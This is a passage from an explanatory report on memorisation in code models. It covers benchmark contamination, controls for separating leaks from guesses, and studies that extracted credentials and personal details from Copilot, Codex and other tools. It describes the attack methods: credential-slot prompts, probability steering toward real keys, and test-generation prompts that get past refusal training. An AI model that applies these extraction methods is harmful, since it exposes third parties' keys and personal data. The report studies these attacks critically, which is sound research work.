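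Those examples are not equally strong evidence of memorisation. Gemini received only a task's ID and returned the substance of the bug report and the corrected pattern for checking usernames. Neither could have come from the prompt, so this example is convincing.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix for that task was to delete those lines, so Claude had reproduced Astropy's older source code. This is clear evidence that it had memorised code, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the solution.

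OpenAI says GPT-5.2 gave the exact solution to a Django task. The two added lines match, but the model put them earlier in the function than Django's developers did, before a step that looks for the username under another name, so some valid logins would fail. The task description also came close to stating the fix. If only exact matches counted as memorised, this answer would be excluded, but counting near-exact matches might include an answer that the model had partly worked out.

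OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks produced strong matches, so readers can't calculate a memorisation rate from the study. It does show that early-2026 models from three leading developers could reproduce specific public code. People have widely copied and discussed these popular projects, so their code is more likely to leak than code from an obscure repository.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there, and no model produced a complete reference solution word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

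## How can a leak be told from a good guess?

A model can write out a function from its training corpus without having memorised it. Take this one:

```python
def average(numbers):
    """Return the mean of a list of numbers."""
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

Almost any code model can write the third line of some functions from the first two. If a file in the training corpus contains such a function, the prefix-suffix test records a match, even though a model that had never seen the file would have produced the same line. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter example. After `range(10`, the best suggestion is a closing bracket, whether or not the model remembers the file.

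The prompt may also contain the answer. If a comment above the tea shop's function lists the steeping times, the model can copy aunt Mo's 11 minutes from it. In their tests, Pappu and colleagues excluded examples whose missing part was shorter than ten tokens or closely resembled the prompt. The length rule removes closing brackets, but a conventional function can run to 50 tokens and still be easy to predict.

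### Comparing with text the model never saw

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, published in July 2026, argues that researchers should run the same test on similar text that wasn't in the training corpus. If the model reproduces this unseen text just as often, its matches with the training text aren't evidence of memorisation.

One of its experiments used OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. The researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the cutoff. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it word for word.

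| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, set from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation with ten-token continuations, but almost none with 50-token ones. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

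The paper also turns the comparison into a test for a single passage. Suppose a researcher has the tea shop's function and 99 similar functions that other shops published after the model's training ended. For each function, the researcher calculates a score, the probability that the model would produce the true continuation. If c of the N controls score at least as high as the tea shop's function, then

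p = (1 + c) / (N + 1)

If the model never saw the tea shop's function, the function's score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of 100, so it would come first only 1% of the time. A first place gives p = 1/100 and is fairly good evidence that the model memorised the function. If four of the controls scored at least as high, p would be 5/100. With 99 controls, p can't fall below 1/100, so a researcher who wants stronger evidence needs more controls. A low rank doesn't show that the model failed to memorise the function, because another prompt might still extract it.

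This test also deals with prompts that give the answer away. The researchers repeated a published method that automatically searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 13B with a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. A prompt that can draw out text the model has never seen also raises the controls' scores, so the test does not report a leak.

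The result is only as reliable as the controls, which should resemble the tested text in source, format and length. Such controls can be hard to find for code. Programmers copy old code into new projects, so the model may have already seen a function that was published last month. Using such a function as a control makes the test too cautious, which is the safer error. A company's unusual internal rules may have no close match, in which case the researcher has to use looser controls and say so.

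An attacker can't always obtain the text a model has memorised. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers calibrated Llama 3.1 70B against a later book by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But some of those passages were so improbable that an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker would get only 12.3% of the book word for word. The paper therefore reserves the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and that someone could realistically get the model to produce.

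### Comparing with a model that never saw the text

A researcher can also change the model instead of the text. A training example is counterfactually memorised if a model trained on it reproduces it and a similar model that didn't see it does not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for language models because most existing measures mainly picked up familiar phrases, public knowledge and templates that occur many times in a corpus.

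Pappu and colleagues adapted the definition to near-exact matches in code. They divide the edit distance between the output and the original by the length of the longer text. The example counts as memorised if the result is at most 0.1 for the model that trained on it and above 0.1 for the control model. The `average` function fails this test because both models would write it. The tea shop's function passes if only the model that trained on it outputs the 11 minutes.

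A strict test needs a separate control model for each example, trained on everything except that example. Pappu and colleagues had 6,554 synthetic examples, so this would have taken 6,554 extra training runs. They instead used one control model trained on none of the examples.

For a large model, even one extra training run may cost too much, so researchers often use a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. If the developers later trained the model on a new set of code, the checkpoint can stand in for a model that never saw that set. The substitute is imperfect because the later model has also learned from everything else in the new set and may have become better at programming in general.

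### The same behaviour in different code

All the comparisons so far rely on matching text. A model could also leak a company's pricing rule by writing a new function that calculates the same prices. This is called functional memorisation. Meeus and colleagues, at Meta and Imperial College London, published a method for measuring it in June 2026.

They took the functions that the later and earlier versions of each model had written for their text comparison and ran them, along with the originals, on the same test inputs. The similarity between an original x and a generated function x* is the share of inputs on which they behave identically:

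SIM_func(x, x*) = (1/N) × Σₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(x*, Iₖ)]

Here Iₖ is one of N test inputs, and Exec is everything observable when the function runs: the value it returns, errors, printed text, changes to data, and calls to other programs. The bracket is 1 if all of this is the same for both functions and 0 otherwise.

Meeus and colleagues count a function as memorised in behaviour only if it meets three conditions, where x_T comes from the later version and x_R from the earlier one:

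- **The later version reproduces the behaviour:** SIM_func(x, x_T) ≥ 0.8.
- **The text is different:** the BLEU score between x and x_T is below 0.75.
- **The earlier version doesn't reproduce the behaviour:** SIM_func(x, x_R) < 0.8.

Running functions from real projects is laborious because most of them depend on other files, databases or online services. Meeus and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, build stand-ins for these and design ten inputs per function. They accepted a result only if the original function ran without error on at least eight inputs, the inputs ran at least 80% of its lines, and it produced at least two different outcomes. The agent produced usable results for about 90% of the functions in most of the data sets. Without an agent's freedom to experiment, the same model successfully prepared only 12.8% of one set of Python functions.

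The largest model, OLMo-3-32B, reproduced the behaviour but not the text of 1.0% to 3.4% of the selected functions. The rate was 3.4% for C and Rust, and 1.7% for Java and Go. The rate was 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.3% to 0.5% for two older models, StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B.

An audit that uses only text comparison or only a behavioural test will miss much of what the other finds. Text comparison would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged for OLMo-3-32B, and 66.9% of the functions that text comparison flagged did not behave like the originals. In one example, the model reproduced a request to the book site Goodreads almost word for word but replaced the hard-coded key with a variable name. The behavioural test scored this function at zero because its behaviour differed on every input, although most of the code had leaked.

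### Commission rates in three Bulgarian cities

The study's main example is a function that calculates a salesperson's commission. The training function contains these rates:

| City | Sales up to 500 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10,000 | Above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | 5% | 7% | 8% | 12% |
| Varna | 4.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 13% |
| Plovdiv | 5.5% | 8% | 12% | 14.5% |

The prompt was only the function's first line, which shows that the function takes a city and a sales volume and returns a commission rate. The line contains no city names or numbers.

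The original stores each rate next to its sales limit and goes through the list until it reaches a limit that covers the sales. For sales of 700 in Varna, it passes 500, stops at 1,000 and returns 7.5%. OLMo-3-32B's later version stores only the rates and puts the limits in a chain of `if` statements. For the same input, it picks the second rate and also returns 7.5%.

On invalid inputs, such as an unknown city or negative sales, the original function stops with an error, while the model's version may return a number. The two functions agreed on 80% of the test inputs, just enough to meet the first condition. The BLEU score was 0.26, far below the limit of 0.75. The earlier version of the model wrote a function with flat rates for New York, Los Angeles and other American cities, and it agreed with the original on none of the inputs.

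The later version's 7.5% for Varna is strong evidence of memorisation, because general programming skill can't explain it. It is poor evidence that the model leaked a secret, though, because the table comes from a programming exercise. *Chapter 4.1. More Complex Conditions*, part of a free textbook from the Bulgarian programming school SoftUni, includes an exercise on calculating commissions for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv with exactly these limits and rates. The training corpus also contained several differently written versions of the function, as one would expect if many students had published their answers.

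Another of the study's examples decides whether a driver gets no speeding ticket, a small one or a big one, with speed limits of 60 and 80 that rise by 5 on the driver's birthday. CodingBat's *caught_speeding*, an exercise on a public practice site, has the same rules.

### Who chose the functions, and who counted as unexposed?

These exercises should not have been in the sample. Meeus and colleagues wanted functions whose logic an owner would reasonably expect to keep confidential, so they prompted a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to select the functions and reject tutorials and homework. It still accepted the exercises, and even gave the speeding function a severity of 3 out of 10.

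The filter accepted only 7% to 10% of the functions checked, so the rates of 0.3% to 3.4% don't apply to code in general. They don't quite apply to confidential logic either, because students publish many solutions to the same exercise, which gives a model more chances to learn the rules than it would have with one company's pricing function. The data for C, Rust, Java and Go, and part of the Python data, came from Stack-Edu, a collection chosen for its educational value, where exercises are likely to be common.

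The earlier versions were also imperfect controls. The earlier version of OLMo-3 had already trained on Stack-Edu, and that of StarCoder on the Python code, which lowers the measured rates, as in the text comparison. But the later versions had also trained on much other code, and Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent leaks may reflect better general ability.

How plausible that is depends on the function. One of their Go examples limits how many requests a program accepts per second, using the standard leaky bucket method. The earlier version got the logic wrong and the later one got it right, as one would expect if the model had become better at programming. Better programming ability wouldn't explain a model reproducing arbitrary commission rates.

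In C, the later version of OLMo-3-32B matched the behaviour of 8.1% of the functions and the earlier version 6.3%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points, yet 3.4% counted as memorised in behaviour alone. The earlier version must therefore have matched some functions that the later one got wrong, amounting to at least 1.6% of all the C functions. The model may have forgotten them, or small differences in its output may have moved them across the 80% threshold. If such differences removed some matches, they probably also created others, which added to the 3.4%. The net gain of 1.8 points is a more cautious estimate for C.

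The cleanest comparison is probably CraneCode, a Python collection that a model had heavily rewritten from older code, so the earlier version had at most seen something similar. The later version matched the behaviour of 89 of the 4,510 functions with usable results, or 2.0%. After Meeus and colleagues removed the functions that the earlier version also matched and those that a text comparison would have caught, 1.0% remained.

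The 80% threshold is also a choice. The main example only just meets it and would have failed at 90%. Meeus and colleagues tried other thresholds and found that the later version of OLMo-3-32B always matched more functions than the earlier one, so the existence of an effect doesn't depend on choosing 80%. But the threshold does affect which functions count as matches. If a function returns "no" for eight of the ten test inputs and "yes" for two, a generated function that always returns "no" scores 80% without containing any of the logic. Conversely, a model that reproduced Varna's rates perfectly and invented the rest might score 30% or 40% and not count, even though a third of the table had leaked.

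The agent's choice of inputs adds some noise. When Meeus and colleagues repeated the test with other agents, the correlations between the agents' scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.79. That is reasonable agreement for a procedure this complicated, but only about 2% of the CraneCode functions matched, so a few changed verdicts can noticeably alter the rate.

### Trade secrets in program logic

The finding weakens a common reassurance from vendors, that their model never reproduces customers' code word for word. Even if that is true, the model can still reproduce what the code does, which matters to a company that wants to protect a pricing formula or a fraud rule. Copilot's optional filter for public code compares text, so it would probably miss a restructured function like the one with the commission rates.

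Checking behaviour is much slower. The agent averaged two to five minutes per function, too long for a large codebase, let alone a live suggestion. Meeus and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could tell from the code whether two functions do the same thing. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 68% of the functions with matching behaviour while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. BLEU found 29% at the same false-alarm rate. But because matches are rare, even a 1% rate produces many false alarms. Among the 4,510 CraneCode functions, the judge would find about 61 of the 89 matches and wrongly flag about 44 other functions. It could produce a list for people or agents to check, but its judgement alone wouldn't prove a leak.

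An outsider would struggle to confirm such a leak, as with the tea shop's 11 minutes, because the earlier version's invented rates for New York look as believable as the real rates for Varna.

The law also treats copied text and copied logic differently. Copyright protects how a program is written but generally not the method it carries out, so it protects less against a function that does the same thing in different code. Even for text, Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it fairly easily. A passage that takes 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract would presumably not count as a copy.

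Trade-secret law can protect a method, but generally only while its owner keeps it secret. All the functions in the study came from openly available training data, so even those that weren't exercises had probably lost that protection before any model saw them. The study shows that a model can learn a rule and reproduce it in a new form. A real trade secret is at risk when a model trains on code that has never been public, and the results for the study's four models don't include a leak rate for such code.

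## Have real credentials and personal details been drawn out of completion tools?

Researchers have got Copilot and similar tools to suggest credentials that also appear in public code. A credential is a password, API key, token or other string that grants access to a system. Outsiders can check whether one works by trying it with the service that issued it, whereas they can rarely confirm that a model has leaked a company's pricing rule. When researchers tried some of the suggested credentials, only two worked, and both were examples from a payment company's documentation. The evidence on personal details is harder to interpret, because a model can guess an email address from a name, but not a random key.

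### Why training code contains keys and names

A program that takes payments or sends text messages has to identify itself to an online service, usually with an API key. Developers should keep the key outside the code, but some paste it in to get the program working and later publish it with the key still there. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) lists source code, configuration files and documentation as places where developers accidentally leave credentials. Programmers often include names and email addresses on purpose, to sign their files and say whom to contact. Test data sometimes includes real people's records.

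For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security scanned The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories compiled for training language models. In late July 2026 the company tested each candidate credential on the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. Half of these had been public for more than two years, and the oldest dated from 2009.

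Truffle Security sells secret scanning, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. Checking whether the issuing service accepts a credential is a fairly objective test of whether it works, but some working credentials aren't secret. The total includes 33,343 Google API keys, and developers are meant to put some keys of this type in web pages, for example to display a map.

The company also reports that leaks have become more frequent. It found 3.7 working credentials per million files last changed in 2014 and 11.6 per million files last changed in 2025. But the owners of the older credentials have had eleven more years to cancel them, so part of the rise would appear even if developers had always leaked at the same rate.

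The scan shows what a model could memorise from this corpus, but not whether any model has done so. The working credentials appeared in about 1.1 million places, an average of two each, so at most about a quarter of them can have appeared five or more times. Models mainly memorise what they see repeatedly, so most of these credentials would be hard to extract.

### Well-formed, published and working keys

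Suppose a delivery service issues keys made of `tea_` followed by 24 random letters and digits. A model that has learned the format can write `tea_` and make up the rest, producing a key that looks valid but doesn't work.

There are 62²⁴ possible keys, or about 10⁴³, so a made-up key will practically never match one in published code by chance. If a suggested key appears in published code and wasn't in the request, the model has almost certainly memorised it. One exception is a key that a completion tool generated and a developer then published, because a search will find it if the tool generates the same string again.

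A published key may be useless to a thief because its owner has cancelled it or because a developer copied it from a manual. Confirming that a key works requires trying it on the service, and researchers have good reason not to try strangers' keys on live accounts.

### Copilot and CodeWhisperer

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023; not the group that built SPELL) ran the largest of these tests on commercial completion tools in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*. They chose 18 types of credential and took 50 public GitHub files containing each type. They removed the credentials from all 900 files, placed the cursor where the first credential in each file had been and recorded the tool's suggestions. The attack uses the code around the cursor to exploit the model's tendency to continue a familiar file as it appeared in the training data.

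Four filters then decided which suggestions were well-formed. The first checked the format, and the others removed strings with too little variety, obvious patterns such as `abcd`, or English words. Variety here means Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

In this formula, p(x) is the share of the string's characters that are x. A string that is half `a` and half `b` scores 1 bit per character, and a string of 16 different characters scores 4. The suggestions that passed the format check averaged 4.46 bits, and the filter removed anything below 2.34.

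Huang and colleagues searched GitHub for the remaining strings. The last column below shows the number of cases where the tool restored the exact credential they had removed.

| Tool | Suggestions | Well-formed | Found in public code | Same as the removed credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 | 103 |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 | 11 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 | 11 |
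| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 | 8 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 | 4 | 3 |

Copilot produced 200 matches and CodeWhisperer 18, but Copilot could offer ten suggestions at a time and CodeWhisperer only one. As a share of suggestions, the two tools are almost equal, at 2.5% and 2.4%. About four in five of Gemini's suggestions were well-formed, but only 8 of those 445 strings turned up on GitHub, so a correct format is weak evidence that a credential is real.

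The 103 restored credentials are strong evidence that Copilot's model had memorised them. But they gave the researchers nothing new, because they were still visible on GitHub in the files used for the test. An attacker would gain more from the other 97, which came from outside the file in the editor. The most damaging leak would be of a credential that its owner has deleted from GitHub but not cancelled. A search of current code can't confirm such a leak, so the counts may be too low for these cases.

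Huang and colleagues checked only three of the 18 credential types to see whether the suggested credentials worked. All three were keys for trying out payment services without real money. Two keys worked, both issued by the payment company Stripe. Five of the six tools had suggested one of them, and four had suggested the other. Both were examples from Stripe's documentation, which explains why so many tools suggested them. The study therefore confirmed no working private credential, but it does not show how many credentials of the other 15 types would have worked.

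Real surrounding code affected the results. When Huang and colleagues wrote short contexts by hand instead, about 1% of Copilot's suggestions matched public code, and none of CodeWhisperer's did.

They also turned on Copilot's optional filter for public code and concluded that it barely helped, because the share of well-formed credentials found on GitHub fell only from about 7% to 5%. But the total number of well-formed credentials also fell, from 2,702 to 1,396. Going by their rounded percentages, the number found on GitHub dropped from 200 to somewhere between 55 and 85, so the filter removed more than half of the memorised credentials but still missed many.

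The drop was probably larger for the restored credentials than for the others. This may be because the filter compares a suggestion together with the code around it, and a restored credential sits in code that is already public.

### What a memorised key looks like to the model

Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, looked at whether a model assigns different probabilities to real keys than to invented ones as it writes them. They had the open model StarCoder2-15B fill in missing keys in 2,400 public files, then compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones.

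They found four patterns:

- **Rising certainty.** The first few tokens of a real key have low probabilities, and the later ones have high probabilities.
- **Higher probabilities overall.** The tokens of real keys are generally more probable than those of invented keys.
- **A clear lead.** In a real key, the chosen token is usually far more probable than the runner-up.
- **Less repetition.** Some invented keys fall into a loop such as `2-2-2-2`, which lowers their entropy.

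The model becomes more certain as it writes a memorized key because each character can rule out other stored keys. For example, it may have stored dozens of keys that begin with `tea_` but perhaps only one that begins with `tea_7Qm`, which determines the remaining characters. If the model is inventing a key, `7Qm` doesn't help predict the next character. When StarCoder2 produced real Google keys, the token at the tenth step always had a probability above 0.9, while in invented keys that probability varied widely.

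These patterns detect memorisation, but they don't distinguish real secrets from well-known examples. Nie and colleagues trained a small scoring model on them to recognise tokens from real keys. On DeepSeek-Coder, only 47% of the tokens the scoring model flagged came from real keys, because DeepSeek-Coder had memorised a key containing the word "EXAMPLE" from public documentation.

Nie and colleagues then used the scores to steer five open models towards real keys. They made 1,200 attempts on each model, using files they had left out of the earlier analysis. Of the 6,000 results, 2,684 were well-formed and 1,076 counted as real. Searching for the most probable strings without the scores found 845 real keys with the same files, so most of the leakage didn't depend on the new method.

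A key counted as real if the service accepted it or if it appeared on GitHub and wasn't obviously an example. Nie and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, so it is unclear how many of the 1,076 keys worked. Stripe's test keys were the most common type. The two documentation keys that Huang and colleagues found work and contain no English word that marks them as examples, so this procedure would probably have counted them as real. The five models completed the same files, so the total can include one key up to five times.

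The result depended heavily on which credential types were tested. On eight further types, the steered models produced 1,139 well-formed strings in 4,000 attempts, but only 81 counted as real. Nie and colleagues could not confirm any of the 101 well-formed GitHub access tokens the models produced.

To steer the model this way, an attacker must run an open model or use a service that lets them see and change token probabilities. Copilot users can't do this because the editor shows them only suggestions.

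### Personal details from Codex

Matches are easy to interpret for random keys but harder for most personal details, which aren't random. In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) looked for both keys and personal details in the output of Codex, the model then behind Copilot. They queried Codex through OpenAI's API, so their results show what the model could produce before Copilot's filters were applied.

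They wrote 512 short beginnings of code or data, each designed to make the model supply one of 19 kinds of information, such as a phone number, an illness or a password. They collected five responses to each, 2,560 in total. An automatic filter kept 1,443 of them using membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in a model's training corpus. The filter was imprecise. On CodeParrot, whose corpus is public, it kept 89% of the responses that came from the corpus, but 84% of the responses it kept did not come from there.

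The researchers then searched GitHub for the text of the 1,443 responses and kept the 124 that had between 1 and 100 matches. More than 100 matches suggested a stock phrase, and a response with no matches couldn't be checked. Two of the researchers read the 124 and judged 43 to be leaks.

Niu and colleagues describe this as about 8% of their prompts (43 divided by 512), but it is 1.7% of responses.

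Only 13 of the 43 leaks concerned the person or subject named in the request. The other 30 revealed details of someone else, often a person listed in the same file. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that checks against word-for-word copying were working. A simpler explanation is that many requests contained only a common first name, which doesn't identify a particular person.

Fifteen of the leaks were dates of birth. A century contains only about 36,500 dates, so a date invented by a model will often match one that appears somewhere on GitHub. The researchers read the surrounding code to make sure each date was somebody's birthday, but that doesn't show the model had memorized it. An email address containing an unusual name would be much better evidence.

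Only four of the leaks reported in CodexLeaks were passwords, keys or other secrets. One password printed in the paper has the format of a hash, the scrambled form in which websites store passwords, which can't be typed in to log in. The researchers didn't try any logins, so CodexLeaks doesn't report how many of the credentials worked.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker would do better to search GitHub directly. They searched for the text of the prompts behind the 43 leaks and found personal information for nine of them. The comparison favours the model, since they chose prompts that had already made it leak something. Still, it suggests that a model can reveal details that a person wouldn't easily find by searching for the same words.

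### Newer models in 2026

The most recent test of this kind covers general models rather than completion tools. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 to write ordinary functions that handle personal data, then test cases for those functions. Test cases need sample values, and some of the values the models supplied came from real people. The attack exploits the fact that refusal training is aimed more at open requests for private data than at routine programming requests.

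The models still refused between 30% and 40% of the requests. Each of the three GPT models received 6,000 requests and produced, on average, 1,489 values that a judge model rated plausible. About 302 of these appeared on GitHub between 1 and 100 times, and human reviewers accepted 106 as real personal information. The two DeepSeek models averaged 80 such values.

The reviewers rejected about two-thirds of the GPT values that had passed the GitHub search, mostly because they were test data or described fictional people. Without this review, the study would have reported nearly three times as many leaks.

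Ge and colleagues count account names as secrets, although an account name alone grants no access. Account names made up half of the confirmed secrets from the GPT models. The reviewers also confirmed an average of about 13 passwords and 8 secret keys per GPT model, but nobody tested whether any of them worked.

The requests also included realistic fragments to discourage the models from answering with the placeholder name "John Doe". Some of these fragments came from leaks that the researchers had confirmed, so a model could have copied or completed a partial answer already in the request.

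For comparison, Ge and colleagues ran the CodexLeaks method on the same five models. It drew a confirmed secret in 6.1 of every thousand responses, close to the 6.4 that Niu and colleagues had reported for Codex three years earlier. The two groups didn't judge the same responses, so the similarity may be partly chance, but it gives no sign that the problem had gone away. It is unknown how often Copilot's own version of GPT-4.1 leaked secrets.

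### Usernames, emails and locations from Copilot

Cheng and colleagues, whose jailbreaks are described earlier, also tried to extract personal details from Copilot. They first had Copilot complete the addresses of GitHub profiles, which produced usernames. For each username that existed, they left variables for Copilot to fill in with the person's email address and location. They then compared the suggestions with the details shown on the person's profile.

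| What Copilot suggested | Number checked | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usernames that exist on GitHub | 2,704 | 2,173 | 80.4% |
| Exact email addresses | 712 users who display one | 54 | 7.6% |
| Exact locations | 1,109 users who display one | 100 | 9.0% |
| Partly matching locations | The same 1,109 users | 214 | 19.3% |

Cheng and colleagues present these results as leaks from the training corpus. Some of them may be, but the study has no control group, and each kind of match could also occur without a leak.

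A username that a model makes up can match a real account by chance. GitHub hosts hundreds of millions of repositories, and its users have already taken most short names, common first names with a number, and simple pairs of words, so somebody probably has a name like `mabel42`. Copilot may well have memorised the usernames of famous accounts, but those appear publicly in the address of every project published under them. To interpret the 80.4%, a researcher would need to know what share of equally ordinary made-up names also belong to real accounts.

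Many people also use the same name across services. If someone's username is `mabelteapot`, an obvious guess for their email address is that name at a popular webmail provider. Copilot was given the username, so it could construct the address without having memorized anything about the person. Guessing with popular providers could plausibly produce 54 correct addresses among 712 users. However, Copilot's email filter may have suppressed some addresses that the model had memorized.

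The locations are the weakest evidence. The study's abstract calls them "physical addresses", but a GitHub profile has a free-text field in which people usually write a city or country, if anything, which isn't enough to find someone's home. A partial match required only that one text contain the other, so "India" counted as correct for someone who had written "Pune, India". A model that guessed a few populous countries, using the language of the username as a clue, would be right about many people.

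### A control group for the Copilot results

A researcher could separate leakage from guessing by asking Copilot the same questions about people it can't have memorised. These people would have joined GitHub after the model's training corpus was complete, and their details shouldn't appear in older code. The researcher would also have to match the two groups on username style and country, because the names Copilot generated might otherwise be more ordinary, with email addresses that are easier to guess.

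In the table below, the first row is real and the two control groups are invented.

| Group | Users with an email address | Exact matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' users | 712 | 54 | 7.6% |
| Invented control A | 712 | 50 | 7.0% |
| Invented control B | 712 | 5 | 0.7% |

The published figure of 54 matches is compatible with the results of either control. With control A, Copilot does almost as well on strangers as on people who may be in its corpus, so chance alone could easily produce the gap of four matches, and the study would offer no good evidence of leakage. With control B, guessing explains about five of the 54 matches, and memorisation is the best explanation for most of the other 49.

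Cheng and colleagues could run an easier check with the locations they already have. They could shuffle Copilot's answers, so that each of the 1,109 users receives the location suggested for somebody else, and count the matches again. If 250 of the shuffled answers still matched, only about 64 of the original 314 matches would depend on the individual user. Some of those 64 could still be guesses from the username, since a Polish name makes Poland a likely location.

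The emails are worth checking one by one, because an address that repeats the username proves little when Copilot could have guessed it. If Copilot answered `mabelteapot` with `orders@harbour-blend.example`, and the profile displayed exactly that address, a guess would be very unlikely. A few such cases would be more convincing than the total of 54 matches. Meeus and colleagues' approach of comparing a model with an earlier version would also help, but only GitHub or its suppliers could run that test on Copilot.

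Cheng and colleagues confirmed details by comparing them with public profiles, so they could confirm only what was still public when they checked. They could not confirm an address that someone had since removed, and the people who had removed theirs have the most to lose.

### GitHub's response

Niu and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub and OpenAI before publishing. GitHub acknowledged that users upload private and copyrighted material and pointed to its procedure for requesting the removal of content that breaks its policies, but it didn't specifically address the leaks from Copilot's model. OpenAI hadn't replied by the time of publication. Removing a file from GitHub doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, and a leaked credential keeps working until someone revokes it.

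GitHub addresses suggested secrets most clearly in Salva's guide for customers, which says Copilot cuts a suggestion short when it reaches an email address, IP address or hard-coded credential. If that check was already running in July 2023, it missed the 2,702 well-formed credentials that Huang and colleagues recorded. They didn't report the two working keys they found as a vulnerability, because Stripe itself had published both.

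## What changes when the training corpus is a company's private code?

Most leaks that researchers have confirmed were of public code, which they could look up on GitHub. Models also train on private code, including a vendor's internal code, a customer's repositories and what users send while they edit. The risk of leaking this code depends on how strongly the model memorises it and who can query the model.

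### Microsoft's code and the custom models of 2024

GitHub's mid-training corpus included internal code, and the company later added data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot. GitHub credits this data with higher acceptance rates in several languages and plans to add data from its own employees' sessions. Any Copilot user can query the resulting models, so GitHub has accepted the risk that users could extract its private code, which its customers worry about for their own code.

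In 2024 GitHub began a limited beta of custom models for Copilot Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. Each was a version of the completion model fine-tuned on one customer's code. According to GitHub's instructions, *Creating a custom model for GitHub Copilot*, an organisation's owner chose one, several or all of its repositories for training. The owner could also let GitHub train on developers' prompts, Copilot's suggestions, and a snapshot of the code 30 seconds after a developer accepted a suggestion.

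GitHub copied customers' code to a training system on Microsoft's Azure cloud, deleted the temporary copies afterwards and isolated customers' models from one another on the network. It promised never to use one customer's data to train another's model. These measures protect customers from one another, but a model can still memorise the code it was trained on, and deleting the training files does not remove that code from the model's weights.

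The beta has probably ended. GitHub's documentation still listed instructions for creating a custom model in July 2025, but by April 2026 its menu of AI model settings no longer included them. GitHub now uses "custom models" to mean models that customers run themselves or get from another provider and connect to Copilot. It doesn't appear to have announced a general release of the fine-tuned models or their withdrawal. The fine-tuned models remain the clearest public example of how a vendor would build such a product.

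### The policy of April 2026

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on session data from individual subscribers on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* says the policy also covers the newer Max plan, which GitHub's announcement doesn't mention. Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise are exempt, as is work in enterprise-owned repositories, whichever plan the developer has.

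The data includes the code around the cursor, other code sent to the model, comments, file names, the repository's structure, and the suggestions a developer accepts or changes. GitHub may share it with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. Anyone who had already opted out of GitHub's earlier data collection stays opted out. For everyone else, opting out is not retroactive. In its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub promises only to stop collecting data from that point on.

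GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies stored on its servers. But when a developer works on a private file, Copilot has to send pieces of it to the model, and GitHub may train on those pieces. Suppose a developer on a Pro plan keeps 300 files in a private repository and opens 40 of them this month. Much of the code in those 40 files could enter the training data, while the 260 unopened files would mostly stay out of it.

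Session data may also contain many near-copies of the same code, because a tool that sends the surrounding code after every few keystrokes sends nearly the same passage many times in an afternoon. Unless GitHub removes these near-copies before training, one developer's private function could appear in the corpus as often as a popular public one. GitHub says it uses filters to detect and remove sensitive data and removes identifying details where possible, but it gives no figures for how well either works.

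How much of the data a model memorises can also depend on the stage of training that uses it. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier work in which a completion model memorised far less of the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback than of its original training corpus. GitHub didn't say in its announcement which stage will use the session data.

An employer can't rely on a business plan if its staff also use personal ones. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars personal plans for the university's code unless the developer has turned training off and obtained written approval. The exemption for enterprise-owned repositories reduces this problem for large companies, but it doesn't help a small firm whose only programmer keeps the code in a personal account.

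### A small corpus read several times

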